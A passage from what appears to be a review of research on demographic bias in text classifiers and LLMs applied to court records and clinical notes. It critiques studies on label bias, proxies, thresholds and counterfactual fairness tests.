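Explicit doubt is rare, but milder expressions of doubt are common enough that they could affect a classifier. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* counted both kinds in 54,936 admission notes. Most of the notes contained at least one such expression, and notes about Black patients were more likely to contain one.

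Neither study trained a classifier to make medical decisions, but such a classifier could learn unfair judgments from doctors' past decisions. Suppose doctors order fewer tests for patients whom a colleague has called "poor historians", so fewer of them receive a diagnosis. A classifier trained to predict diagnoses would then learn to treat the phrase as a sign of good health.

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that the statement of facts in a criminal judgment is a prosecutor's story, written to justify a finding of guilt. Models trained on such texts process the story as if it were neutral. As a result, a model may still predict a guilty verdict after someone changes the fact on which guilt depended, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *PROSE*.

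### Missing and thin records

Criminal datasets also contain few acquittals. To compensate, developers of an earlier model rewrote real cases to create synthetic innocent ones. Jeong and Lee tested that model on 3,412 real South Korean cases in which the defendant was innocent, and it classified 82.93% of them as guilty. They think the model had learned artificial cues in the rewritten cases instead of the features of real judgments of innocence. However, it was trained on Chinese cases, so the change of country may explain some of the errors.

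In medicine, patients can appear healthy because their records contain little information. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury, none of which is relevant to predicting a stroke. These predictors identify people who see doctors often, so the model may perform differently for people who don't.

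Sometimes the outcome is missing, and the effect depends on what the developer records in its place. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses this using police searches. Suppose officers stop 1,000 drivers from each of two groups. They search 300 drivers from group A, often on weak suspicion, and find contraband on 30. They search 100 from group B and find it on 20.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
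| Finds among searched drivers | 30/300 = 10% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Finds among all drivers, counting the unsearched as innocent | 30/1,000 = 3% | 20/1,000 = 2% |

A model trained only on searched drivers would rate group A as less risky, which reverses the officers' bias. If the developer records every unsearched driver as innocent, the model rates group A as riskier and reproduces the officers' bias. It also reproduces the bias if it learns to predict whom officers search. Hospitals face the same choice when a patient was never tested, and recording "no disease" is the convenient option.

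A group's size in the training data may matter less than developers assume. In *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained three models to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, using 331,794 summaries from a Boston hospital. They calculated how often each code occurred in each patient group, then measured how much those frequencies differed from the frequencies for all patients.

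For the best model, macro-F1 fell steeply as this distance grew, with a correlation of −0.973. Its correlation with a group's share of the data was 0.371 and not statistically significant. Patients aged 90 or over made up only 3.33% of the data, yet the model had its highest precision and recall on them, probably because their illnesses resemble those of the many patients in their seventies and eighties. Their macro-F1, which weights rare and common codes equally, was below average (57.4 against 60.5). There were more than twice as many patients aged 18 to 29, but the model did much worse on them, with a macro-F1 of 49.2.

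That youngest group lies so far from the rest that it dominates the correlation. Without it, the published figures still give about −0.77. But among the ten combinations of race and gender, the correlation was weaker (−0.606) and not statistically significant, so the finding is firmest for age. The paper also tested only one task at one hospital. If the finding holds more widely, adding notes about a small group will help most when the notes describe the illnesses that set the group apart. Copies of majority notes with only the name changed would enlarge the group without making it any less unusual.

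### Annotators' judgments

When the records contain no suitable label, developers pay people to supply one, and those people may disagree. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) asked four people with medical training to rate whether each of 62 terms from earlier research was stigmatizing and whether it was privileging (favouring the patient). The raters agreed on 80.43% of the ratings for stigma but only 47.79% of those for privilege. The tone of a word could also vary between medical specialties.

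Clear instructions help annotators agree. Three annotators agreed closely when they saw each term in its sentence and chose from "stigmatizing", "privileging" and "neutral". But agreement does not prove that a label is right, because clinicians may share a habit of speech that patients would find insulting. If a developer settles disagreements by majority vote and discards the individual answers, the classifier learns the majority's label as if everyone had agreed on it.

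### Associations learned in pre-training

Most developers build a text classifier by adjusting an existing language model to their task. The model has already learned from a large body of text, often by predicting hidden words. This earlier stage, called pre-training, gives the model associations that the developer's own data may not contain.

ClinicalBERT, which Beach and colleagues adapted to find words of doubt, is the general model BERT trained further on notes from one Boston hospital. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) inserted descriptions such as "Black male" into 98 sentences from such notes and hid one word in each. Soetan compared the probability ClinicalBERT gave the hidden word with the probability it gave when the patient was described as a White man, and checked whether each shift matched the notes.

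Of 32 statistically significant shifts in the probabilities ClinicalBERT gave to words, 21 went in the opposite direction from the word frequencies in the notes, including 12 of the 15 shifts for Black patients. For example, "requested" appeared 8.46 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 4.49 times in notes about White patients, yet ClinicalBERT gave the word a lower probability when the patient was Black. Soetan concludes that most of the bias arises inside the model and that rebalancing the training data is therefore unlikely to be enough.

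The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Soetan compared the model only with the hospital notes, but BERT had already learned from other text, and some of the associations may come from that text. Soetan calls these contradictions "amplification", but the term does not fit some of them. The notes use "refused" about twice as often for Black patients, while the model makes it less likely for Black women, which weakens the pattern in the notes. Some contradictions also rest on tiny differences. For example, "agitated" appears 4.38 times per 10,000 words for White patients and 4.62 for Black patients. The paper's tables of results list only 17 of the 32 shifts, and a change in a word's probability does not show that a medical decision would change.

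Wherever the associations came from, someone who had read only the hospital notes would have been wrong about the direction of most of these shifts. A classifier can also learn a generator's associations from synthetic text.

### Proxies

The cost algorithm disadvantaged Black patients even though it did not use race. Removing a group label from the data seldom hides group membership, because other variables correlate with it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, notes that US risk tools omit race but usually include age, and that Black defendants tend to be younger than White ones.

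Text also contains many weaker hints of race. In one study, a model distinguished White from non-White patients by their notes with an area under the curve of 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) later looked more broadly at any differences in content and language that predict race, and warns against the naive use of language models for clinical prediction. A classifier can use such hints without identifying anyone's race with confidence, as long as they improve its fit to the labels.

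Extra information can make a model's predictions worse, though developers often assume it is harmless because the model will give no weight to what it doesn't need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can happen when the label is a stand-in for what the developer wants to know. For example, two people may have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again, because police there catch more of what people do. For the same reason, that person probably committed fewer offences to build up the same arrest record. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its prediction of arrest but worsens its prediction of crime.

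This happens only if the neighbourhood itself has little to do with offending. The researchers illustrated the point with 25,918 felony arrest cases, but they had to simulate the offences because the police never learn of many crimes. A developer deciding whether to remove postcodes from court files also lacks complete data on offending and has to rely on an assumption about it.

### The threshold

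Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of a cutoff normative rather than empirical, and experiments by Jeong and Lee show how much it can change a system's errors. On a benchmark of Chinese criminal cases, an LLM that worked through the elements of the crime step by step convicted 53.21% of the innocent defendants and acquitted 3.93% of the guilty ones. When the same LLM also argued as a defence lawyer, wrongful convictions fell to 10.71%, but wrongful acquittals rose to 33.93%. Jeong and Lee say that adding the lawyer moves the decision boundary and does not improve the reasoning. A court that takes the presumption of innocence seriously would prefer the second system, but the case files alone cannot determine which system is better.

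Using one cutoff for everyone can also be unfair if the same score means different things for different groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that tools that treat women like men may overpredict women's reoffending. If 60% of men with a certain score reoffend but only 40% of women do, a court that detains everyone at or above that score holds women to a stricter standard.

### How staff use the output

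Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that American judges often override the algorithm, and that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is mostly reassuring about over-reliance, the common fear that people will accept a score without checking it. But the overrides may be a different problem, since it is largely unknown whether they make decisions better or worse.

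Doctors corrected only a small part of the cost algorithm's bias. The software referred patients who scored above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could consider enrolling them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 18.3% if patients with the same scores had been picked at random, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been picked. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests this is partly because clinicians may not know that a Black patient's low score can reflect years of under-treatment.

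Over-reliance on a classifier does more lasting damage when the decisions it influences are later used as labels. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have an addiction. A classifier flags 80 of them in group A and 60 in group B, and each flag leads to a diagnosis. Doctors who stay alert also find a quarter of the patients it missed, five in group A and ten in group B. The hospital later uses the recorded diagnoses to test the same classifier.

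| True positive rate of the classifier | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured against everyone who is ill | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Measured against diagnoses, doctors alert | 80/85 = 94% | 60/70 = 86% | 8 points |
| Measured against diagnoses, doctors relying on flags | 80/80 = 100% | 60/60 = 100% | none |

The classifier appears fairer the more the doctors depend on it. Training a successor on these diagnoses would teach it to classify the 20 missed patients in group A and the 40 in group B as healthy.

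Biased wording can spread in the same way. Beach and colleagues cite evidence that biased notes affect the attitudes and decisions of clinicians who read them later. If those clinicians repeat a colleague's doubt about a patient in their own notes, that doubt may appear in the next training set several times.

### What a review of training data can show

A reviewer who looks only at the training data can find some of these problems directly and others only with extra information.

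| Where unfairness enters | What a reviewer can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions as labels | Different outcomes for similar cases | The right outcome, if nobody recorded it |
| Wording | Phrases more common for one group | Whether the doubt was justified |
| Missing or thin records | Small groups, short files, unusual diagnoses | People and outcomes that never entered the records |
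| Annotators | Disagreement, if the individual answers survive | Errors that all annotators share |
| Pre-training | Nothing directly | Associations already in the model's weights |
| Proxies | Words that predict group membership | How heavily the classifier will rely on them |
| Threshold | Nothing | Who falls on either side of the cutoff |
| Use by staff | Traces of an earlier model, if someone logged its advice | How people will respond to the new one |

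Labels are the hardest to review well because a bad label can look valid. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* observes that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure, and that such failures can go unnoticed if ethical review begins only after training. Reviewers can check a label early when the records contain another possible label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a tool called AEquity on health insurance data, using 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. The tool compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels, and could identify the one that produced the least bias.

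Court files rarely offer such a choice, since the ruling is usually the only outcome on record. Sargent and Weber (2021), in *Identifying biases in legal data*, address this by modelling two judges from criminal data in Cook County, Illinois. One decides as a typical judge in the data would, and the other follows one of three definitions of fairness. The difference between their decisions measures the bias, but its size depends on which definition the reviewer picks. *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments* (2025) uses a simpler method, searching the judgments for terms describing religion, nationality and other group traits that appear significantly more often with one outcome than the other. A reviewer can run the same search on synthetic judgments. The search can't distinguish prejudice from a real difference between the cases, so a lawyer still has to read some of them.

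## Evidence on unequal treatment in legal text

Searching judgments can reveal unequal wording, but only testing a model's output can show whether it treats groups unequally. Researchers have tested small classifiers trained on thousands of past cases, and general LLMs that receive the facts of a case in a prompt and return a verdict or a sentence. The classifiers mainly reflect the rulings in their training sets, while the LLMs draw on what they learned in pre-training. Some of the tests described here used real court records, but none measured a system that a court was using to sort or decide cases.

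### Classifiers trained on past cases

Most work on trained classifiers starts from *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of cases from four jurisdictions in five languages. It lets researchers compare a classifier's performance by gender, age, region, language and area of law. The largest gap in each dataset, in macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, was as follows.

| Court | What the classifier predicts | Best and worst group in the comparison with the largest gap |
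|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Which articles a state violated | Cases against Central and Eastern European states 70.2, against other states 48.7 |
| US Supreme Court | Which of 14 issue areas a case concerns | Organisations as respondents 81.1, individuals 74.9 |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court | Whether the court approves a request | Penal law 83.4, public law 56.9 |
| Chinese criminal courts | Which of six bands the prison term falls in | Beijing 66.8, Sichuan 56.4 |

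Few of these gaps look like discrimination against a group of people. Swiss penal law may be easier to predict because judges in that field agree with each other more. A lawyer who relied on the tool would still need to know that it is much weaker in public law.

Group size did not consistently explain the gaps in scores between groups. The least represented group had the lowest score for only four of the ten attributes tested, and Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern with diagnosis codes. Changes over time in a group's mix of outcomes did not explain the gaps either.

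Three years later, T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury ran similar models on the same four datasets. For the human rights court, using models with domain-specific pre-training (extra pre-training on text from the same legal field), they obtained these results:

| Group | Macro-F1 | Refinement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Male applicants | 48.2 | 10.4 |
| Female applicants | 45.1 | 12.5 |
| Applicants aged 35 or under | 42.9 | 25.9 |
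| Applicants aged 36 to 65 | 51.0 | 9.0 |
| Applicants over 65 | 49.1 | 20.7 |
| Cases against Central and Eastern European states | 50.3 | 10.3 |
| Cases against other states | 43.8 | 27.6 |

The gender gap reversed between the two studies. Chalkidis and colleagues reported a macro-F1 of 60.6 for women and 54.4 for men, a lead of 6.2 points for women (their text says 16.2, which does not match their table). T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury found men ahead by 3.1 points, although the court, the period and the type of model were the same. One likely reason is the small number of test cases. Women brought 1,507 of the 9,000 training cases, so a test set with a similar mix would contain about 170 cases by women. Those cases are spread over ten articles, and macro-F1 gives a rare article as much weight as a common one, so a few cases can move the average by several points. The youngest group would have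 only about 100 test cases. T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury averaged five training runs, which reduces random variation from training but not from the choice of test cases. Neither study therefore shows that classifiers of this kind favour one sex.

They also report that domain-specific pre-training consistently improved performance and narrowed the gaps between groups. In the human rights cases, it did help the groups that were behind. Compared with a general model, the score for women rose from 43.9 to 45.1 and the score for applicants over 65 from 44.0 to 49.1, while the score for men barely changed. The effect was the reverse in the Swiss cases, where the largest group, from the Lake Geneva region, gained 1.6 points, while Ticino lost 1.7 and the smallest group, cases from federal bodies, lost 2.0.

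FairLex has no data on race or religion. *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (Girhepuje and colleagues, 2023) covers religion in Indian bail decisions, though with a much simpler model. The researchers trained a decision tree, which classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, on Hindi court documents. They report a disparity of 0.237 between features associated with Hindus and with Muslims. Their measure, demographic parity (another name for statistical parity), compares the shares predicted to receive bail. It does not measure which group's predictions contained more errors.

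### Equal scores, unequal confidence

The refinement scores in the table differ widely between age groups. The classifier is more confident in a wrong prediction than in a right one in 9% of comparisons for applicants aged 36 to 65, and in 26% for those aged 35 or under. A court that sent low-confidence cases to a human would catch fewer of the errors about young applicants.

Groups with similar macro-F1 can have very different refinement scores. Macro-F1 for applicants over 65 was only two points below that of the middle group, but their refinement score was more than twice as high. Among the Swiss cases, north-western Switzerland and the Lake Geneva region had almost the same macro-F1 (71.8 and 71.3), but their refinement scores were 17.2 and 25.3, respectively.

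T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury also conclude, less convincingly, that the groups with the most training data often receive overconfident predictions. They cite the area under the risk-coverage curve, which was 7.0 for the middle age group and below 2 for the other two. But the middle group accounts for 68% of the training cases, so its larger area probably reflects its size, as with the male defendants in the Chinese data. The refinement results for the human rights cases suggest the opposite, since confidence was least trustworthy for the small groups.

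Domain-specific pre-training did not reliably fix this. In the human rights cases, the domain-specific models had worse refinement than the general ones for both the youngest applicants (25.9 against 23.1) and the oldest (20.7 against 17.9).

### Training methods meant to reduce the gaps

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all cases, so a large group has more influence than a small one. Chalkidis and colleagues tried five alternatives. Balanced sampling puts the same number of cases from each group in every training batch. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest error. V-REx penalises differences in error between groups, and IRM trains the model to rely on patterns that hold in every group. Adversarial removal trains a second network to predict the group from the classifier's internal representation of a case, and penalises the classifier when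 the prediction is correct.

Some of these methods helped on some datasets. In the human rights court data, Group DRO raised the score of the worse-served group of states from 44.9 to 49.8, and in the Swiss data it nearly eliminated the gap between languages. Across Swiss areas of law, however, it cut group disparity from 9.6 to 5.6 while the average score fell from 69.4 to 57.5. Even the worst-served area lost four points, so the disparity shrank because the classifier got worse for every group. Adversarial removal had a similar but larger effect on US Supreme Court cases, where it halved the disparity between liberal and conservative decisions but reduced the average score from 78.1 to 41.0.

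No method was best across datasets, and on average the methods did slightly worse than ordinary training, even for the worst-served group. Chalkidis and colleagues note that the same methods had done better in controlled experiments. They attribute the difference to unbalanced groups and outcomes in real court data, and to changes in that mix over time.

T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury added a sixth method, DeepCORAL, which makes the model's internal representations of different groups statistically similar. They also checked how all six methods affected the classifier's confidence. For applicants' gender at the human rights court, balanced sampling reduced the disparity in macro-F1 from 1.55 to 0.26 but increased the disparity in refinement from 1.06 to 1.50. Adversarial removal almost eliminated the disparity in refinement but made the classifier's confidence less informative on average.

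In 29 of the 60 combinations of six methods and ten attributes, the disparity in macro-F1 was smaller than with ordinary training, which is about the number expected by chance. In 17 of those 29, the disparity in refinement grew, which a developer who measured only performance would have missed.

Balanced sampling reduced disparities in both measures for age and for defendant state at the human rights court, but only slightly. For age, the disparity in macro-F1 fell from 3.45 to 3.34. T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury conclude that developers have to choose a method for each dataset and each kind of fairness. This is sound advice, but it requires measuring the result every time, because a method's results elsewhere are a poor guide to how it will perform in a new case.

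### LLMs asked to pass sentence

The largest test of prompted LLMs comes from China. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) created 177,100 versions of the case facts from 1,100 real criminal judgments. Legal experts compiled 65 characteristics that should not affect sentencing, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the trial was broadcast. For each one, the researchers found the sentence in the document that mentioned it and substituted alternatives. They left out crimes for which that characteristic is legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation is in a bribery case. They then asked 16 LLMs for a prison term.

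Hu and colleagues distinguish three measures. Inconsistency is the share of documents for which the LLM's sentence changes when the characteristic changes. Bias is a systematic shift in one direction, such as longer terms for men. Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the LLM's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another. In their example, a man and a woman each actually received 150 months, but the LLM gives the man 100 and the woman 200. This shows bias but not imbalanced inaccuracy, because both sentences are off by 50 months.

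Fifteen models ran at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. On average, changing a characteristic altered the sentence in more than 15% of documents (the paper also gives a figure of about 18%). Some of these changes would probably have occurred anyway, because LLMs can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, and the measure does not correct for this.

The bias test is better protected against noise. For each characteristic, a regression compared the sentences a model gave across versions of the same document, so differences between crimes could not affect the result. With 96 comparisons and a significance threshold of 10%, about ten would look significant by chance even if the model's answers were random. The researchers tested whether each model had more significant results than chance could explain, and 14 of the 15 did. The count was also 14 for imbalanced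 inaccuracy. This calculation probably overstates the certainty somewhat, because it treats the comparisons as independent although they share the same documents.

Where sex or household registration affected sentences, women generally received shorter ones and defendants registered in rural areas received longer ones. Both patterns match earlier research on human judges. Demographic characteristics produced more bias than others, but two of the most influential were the level of the court and whether the defendant had been detained or otherwise restrained before trial. An LLM may have learned that higher courts hear more serious cases and that the police detain more dangerous suspects. It would then be inferring facts missing from the file, which differs from prejudice but could still lengthen someone's sentence.

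More accurate models tended to be more biased, as one would expect if accuracy comes partly from imitating real courts. Accuracy was poor overall, with predicted sentences differing from the real ones by about 65 months on average. Models with more random output showed fewer significant biases, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were fairer, since noise makes any pattern harder to detect. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering. One reasoning model from DeepSeek did not do noticeably better.

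### Names, dialect and the noise floor

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, reached a more reassuring result with newer models. They wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields and made two versions of each. In one criminal case, a 28-year-old accountant with no record has two grams of marijuana and is named either James Smith or Jamal Washington. The LLM chooses between a diversion programme, probation and prison. Other pairs differed in the prestige of a source or the framing of a fact, such as "95% survived" versus "5% died".

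About 5% of decisions changed across 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, which gives an estimate of the noise floor. In criminal justice, swapping names or race flipped 3.7% of decisions across 11 LLMs, which is within that noise. The rate was 0.9% in a separate set of cases about the merits of legal claims. Sources and framing mattered more than demographics across the ten fields, but most of that came from finance and hiring.

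These figures don't rule out racial bias in sentencing. Each model judged only ten criminal pairs with a demographic swap, and the 95% interval around the pooled 3.7% runs from 1.4% to 9.1%. Many of the cases may also have been too easy. If every sensible reader would send a first-time offender with two grams of marijuana to a diversion programme, only a very strong bias would change the answer. A test for racial bias needs borderline cases, where even a weak bias could change the decision.

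The researchers ran a harder test with charges, ages and prior records from the COMPAS data. They gave one model, GPT-5.2, 200 pairs of cases with changed names or race, and its decision flipped in 15 of them (7.5%, with an interval of 4.6% to 12.0%). That interval just includes the noise floor. The flip rate also doesn't show the direction of the changes. If all 15 flips meant a harsher decision for the Black defendant, that would be strong evidence of discrimination, whereas an even split would suggest noise.

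The Chinese and American results are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear. Hu and colleagues asked for an answer in months, so they could detect a shift from 36 months to 38. Basu and Chakraborty offered two or three options, so a shift of that size would usually not have changed the choice. The studies also used different models, different law and very different numbers of cases. Newer LLMs may be fairer, but testing this would require running old and new models on the same cases.

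The same paper tests a remedy in which the LLM only extracts facts, such as the severity of the charge, and fixed rules determine the decision. Across the ten fields, this lowered the flip rate for seven of nine models. For GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted facts inconsistently.

A name is also only one signal of a person's group, and dialect is another. The best-known experiment on dialect is Hofmann and colleagues' *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They showed language models a text supposedly written by a defendant, in either African American English or standard American English, and asked for a verdict without giving any evidence about the crime. The models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. When the choice was between life imprisonment and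 death, they chose death for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. The models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. The method is still useful, because a developer who trains a model to ignore names might overlook dialect. Swapping names, as Basu and Chakraborty did, would not reveal that omission.

### A custody case in Czech law

People also consult LLMs before they reach a court. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, wrote a realistic Czech divorce case and asked four LLMs how the parents should divide the care of their children. In each version, one parent had a problem, such as depression, drug use, violence or heavy debt. The parents were called either Adam and Eve or "Parent1" and "Parent2". The researchers ran every combination 20 times.

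The neutral version matters because the parents' circumstances differ. Eve, like Parent2, took parental leave and earns less, which could explain part of any gap between her and Adam. The table gives the average share of care for the parent who had the problem, and compares the gap between the named parents with the gap between the unnamed ones.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Eve minus Adam | Parent2 minus Parent1 |
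|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 4.0 points | −1.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 17.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 7.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |

Names made no difference to the average gap for Llama 3.3 but added about five points for GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5's result stands out but needs checking. When Eve was violent towards her husband, the model gave her 67.9% of the care on average, compared with 30.0% for the unnamed Parent2. For controlling behaviour, the figures were 60.0% and 38.4%. Eve's figures are close to what Parent2's spouse would have received, so the software may have recorded the other parent's share by mistake in some runs. This is hard to check because, for most successful runs, the researchers kept only the extracted numbers.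 They call their results preliminary and ran no significance tests.

### The lean toward guilty verdicts

A model's errors can harm defendants even when it treats all groups the same. As described earlier, Jeong and Lee found that a model trained partly on synthetic acquittals classified 82.93% of innocent defendants in real Korean cases as guilty. The rate was 9.29% on synthetic acquittals made in the same way as its training data, and 47.60% on a second synthetic set built from cases it had not been trained on. Because the rate rose sharply even between the two synthetic sets, the change of country cannot fully explain the model's failure in Korea.

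Their remedy has the LLM argue as a defence lawyer as well as act as the judge, without changing its training. At each stage, the judge gives a provisional view, the lawyer looks for reasonable doubt, and the judge decides again. On the Korean cases, the effect depended heavily on which LLM was used.

| LLM | Innocent convicted, without and with lawyer | Guilty acquitted, without and with lawyer |
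|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 84.5% → 16.7% | 10.0% → 31.3% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 90.2% → 29.9% | 1.2% → 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 36.7% → 46.4% | 45.1% → 19.1% |

With Llama, adding a defence lawyer increased convictions of innocent defendants. Two commercial models still convicted most innocent defendants with the lawyer. GPT-4.1 mini convicted 58.5%, compared with 59.7% without the lawyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash convicted 62.0%, compared with 76.8%. With the lawyer added, the model trained on synthetic acquittals acquitted 99.6% of the guilty defendants in the second synthetic set.

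Jeong and Lee did not compare groups of defendants, but a model that leans toward guilty verdicts equally for all groups can still burden them unequally. Suppose a model convicts 60% of innocent defendants whatever their background. If 30 of every 100 defendants in one group are innocent and 10 of every 100 in another, it wrongly convicts 18 people in the first group and 6 in the second. The false positive rates are equal and a counterfactual test would not detect the difference, because it comes from decisions about whom to charge.

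### Prior cases and race

The same question of how earlier decisions by police and prosecutors enter a model applies to the newest study of court records. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (Rosen and Culotta, 2026) modelled 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized US city. Its classifier uses the record of a case so far, including the clerk's notes, the charges, the defendant's race, gender and age, and the number of prior cases. It predicts which of 20 events, such as a bond decision or a guilty plea, will occur at the next hearing. Its F1 score, with all events pooled, was 0.57, compared with 0.18 for guesses based on how common each event is. In the test, the classifier was given the number of events to pick at each hearing, which makes the score higher than it would be in practice.

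The researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded the average change in the model's predicted probabilities. The change was 0.32 percentage points for the number of prior cases, 0.17 for age and 0.09 for race. The model gave defendants with many prior cases a lower probability of being released without paying bail. It gave Black defendants a higher probability of receiving a public defender and of having a judge find probable cause, the minimum evidence for a case to continue.

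Rosen and Culotta conclude that the model relies more on legally relevant information than on demographics. The ranking is informative, but the effect sizes are hard to compare because a change from no prior cases to ten is large and has no equivalent for race. The averages also cover all 20 events, many of which are very unlikely at a given hearing, so they could hide a substantial effect on one decision.

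The researchers changed a defendant's race but left the prior cases unchanged. If those cases partly reflect race, the test misses the effect that race has on predictions through them. Suppose two groups offend equally often, but the police patrol one group's neighbourhood more heavily, so 40% of group A and 20% of group B have a prior case. A model that does not use race predicts release for 50% of people with a prior case and 80% of people without one.

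| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have a prior case | 40% | 20% |
| Predicted release rate | 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% = 68% | 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74% |
| Effect of changing only race | none | none |

Prior cases can therefore act as a proxy that carries differences in policing into the prediction. Rosen and Culotta did not test whether this happens in this city. They also did not compare error rates by race, and they say that low sensitivity to race does not establish equal performance. When they removed race, gender and age from the model, its F1 score fell by only 0.003. This may be because demographics have little to do with what happens in court, or because the clerk's notes and prior cases already contain most of the same information.

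A court may have good reasons to consider a defendant's record, so a proxy is not automatically illegitimate. But this model counts earlier cases rather than convictions, including cases the prosecutor declined to pursue. Refused charges appear in more than half of the cases in the sample. The researchers deliberately included more cases with rare outcomes, so that share may not hold for the whole court, but it is high enough to make the count a doubtful measure of past crime. Retraining the model with convictions in place of cases would show whether the gap in predicted release between Black and White defendants shrinks. If it did, part of the gap would come from arrests that never led to a conviction.

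Rosen and Culotta oppose using the model to decide bail, charges, pleas or sentences. They want court observers to use it to find decisions that deserve a closer look. In one domestic violence case, the model predicted with 99.5% confidence that the court would order the defendant to stay away from the victim, but the court did not. The clerk's note explained that nobody had given the court the victim's details, so the model's apparent error pointed to a failure in the handling of the case.

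## Evidence on unequal treatment in medical text

Researchers test medical models in much the same ways as legal ones. Some compare a trained classifier's errors across patient groups, and others run counterfactual tests on general LLMs. The results for LLMs conflict, partly because an LLM can change its advice even when the patient's details stay the same.

### Detecting stigmatizing language

Clinicians use disrespectful wording about some groups of patients more than others, and hospitals could use a classifier to find this wording in their notes. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) trained several classifiers to do this and checked whether they worked equally well on notes about gender-expansive patients (transgender, nonbinary and other people whose gender goes beyond the usual division into male and female).

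The researchers searched 331,794 notes from a Boston hospital for words such as "transgender" and "nonbinary". After reading the candidates, they kept 366 notes about gender-expansive patients and 388 about other patients of similar race, age and language. They labelled a note as stigmatizing if it contained any expression that made the patient seem unreliable or difficult, blamed them for not following treatment, or described their behaviour disparagingly. Misgendering, such as calling a transgender woman "he", also counted. Of the notes about gender-expansive patients, 62.3% were stigmatizing, compared with 25.5% of the others. When misgendering was excluded, the share for gender-expansive patients was 41.8%. The search could find only patients whose gender identity someone had written about, so these percentages may not apply to gender-expansive patients in general.

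The best classifier was 83% accurate on 151 test notes, but it wrongly flagged harmless notes about gender-expansive patients more often than those about other patients. To narrow this gap, the researchers gave each group its own threshold, chosen using the training notes. The counts below are calculated from the rates published in the paper.

| Harmless notes wrongly flagged | Gender-expansive patients | Other patients | Gap |
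|---|---|---|---|
| Misgendering counted, one threshold | 7 of 27 | 6 of 59 | 15.76 points |
| Misgendering counted, separate thresholds | 5 of 27 | 7 of 59 | 6.65 points |
| Misgendering left out, one threshold | 5 of 41 | 5 of 59 | 3.72 points |
| Misgendering left out, separate thresholds | 4 of 41 | 4 of 59 | 2.98 points |

The gap in true positive rates also shrank, from 7.22 points to almost nothing when misgendering was counted, and from 1.13 to 0.65 points when it was not.

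Most of the improvement behind the smallest gaps, 2.98 and 0.65 points, came from leaving out misgendering rather than from the separate thresholds. The thresholds then removed one wrong flag and one correct flag in each group. A single note about a gender-expansive patient moves that group's false positive rate by 2.4 to 3.7 points, so the test set is too small to show whether the remaining gap is real. Leaving out misgendering also makes the task easier by ignoring a harm that the researchers found in 152 of the 366 notes about gender-expansive patients.

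The evidence of unequal errors is stronger for BERT, the general language model, which wrongly flagged 14 of the 27 harmless notes about gender-expansive patients and 5 of the 59 about other patients. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Most of the training notes about gender-expansive patients were stigmatizing, so BERT may have learned to treat words like "transgender" as signs of stigma in themselves.

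Separate thresholds also require the hospital to know each patient's gender identity, which is often missing or wrong in its records. Xue and colleagues therefore describe their method as a proof of concept.

### Predicting diagnoses from real notes

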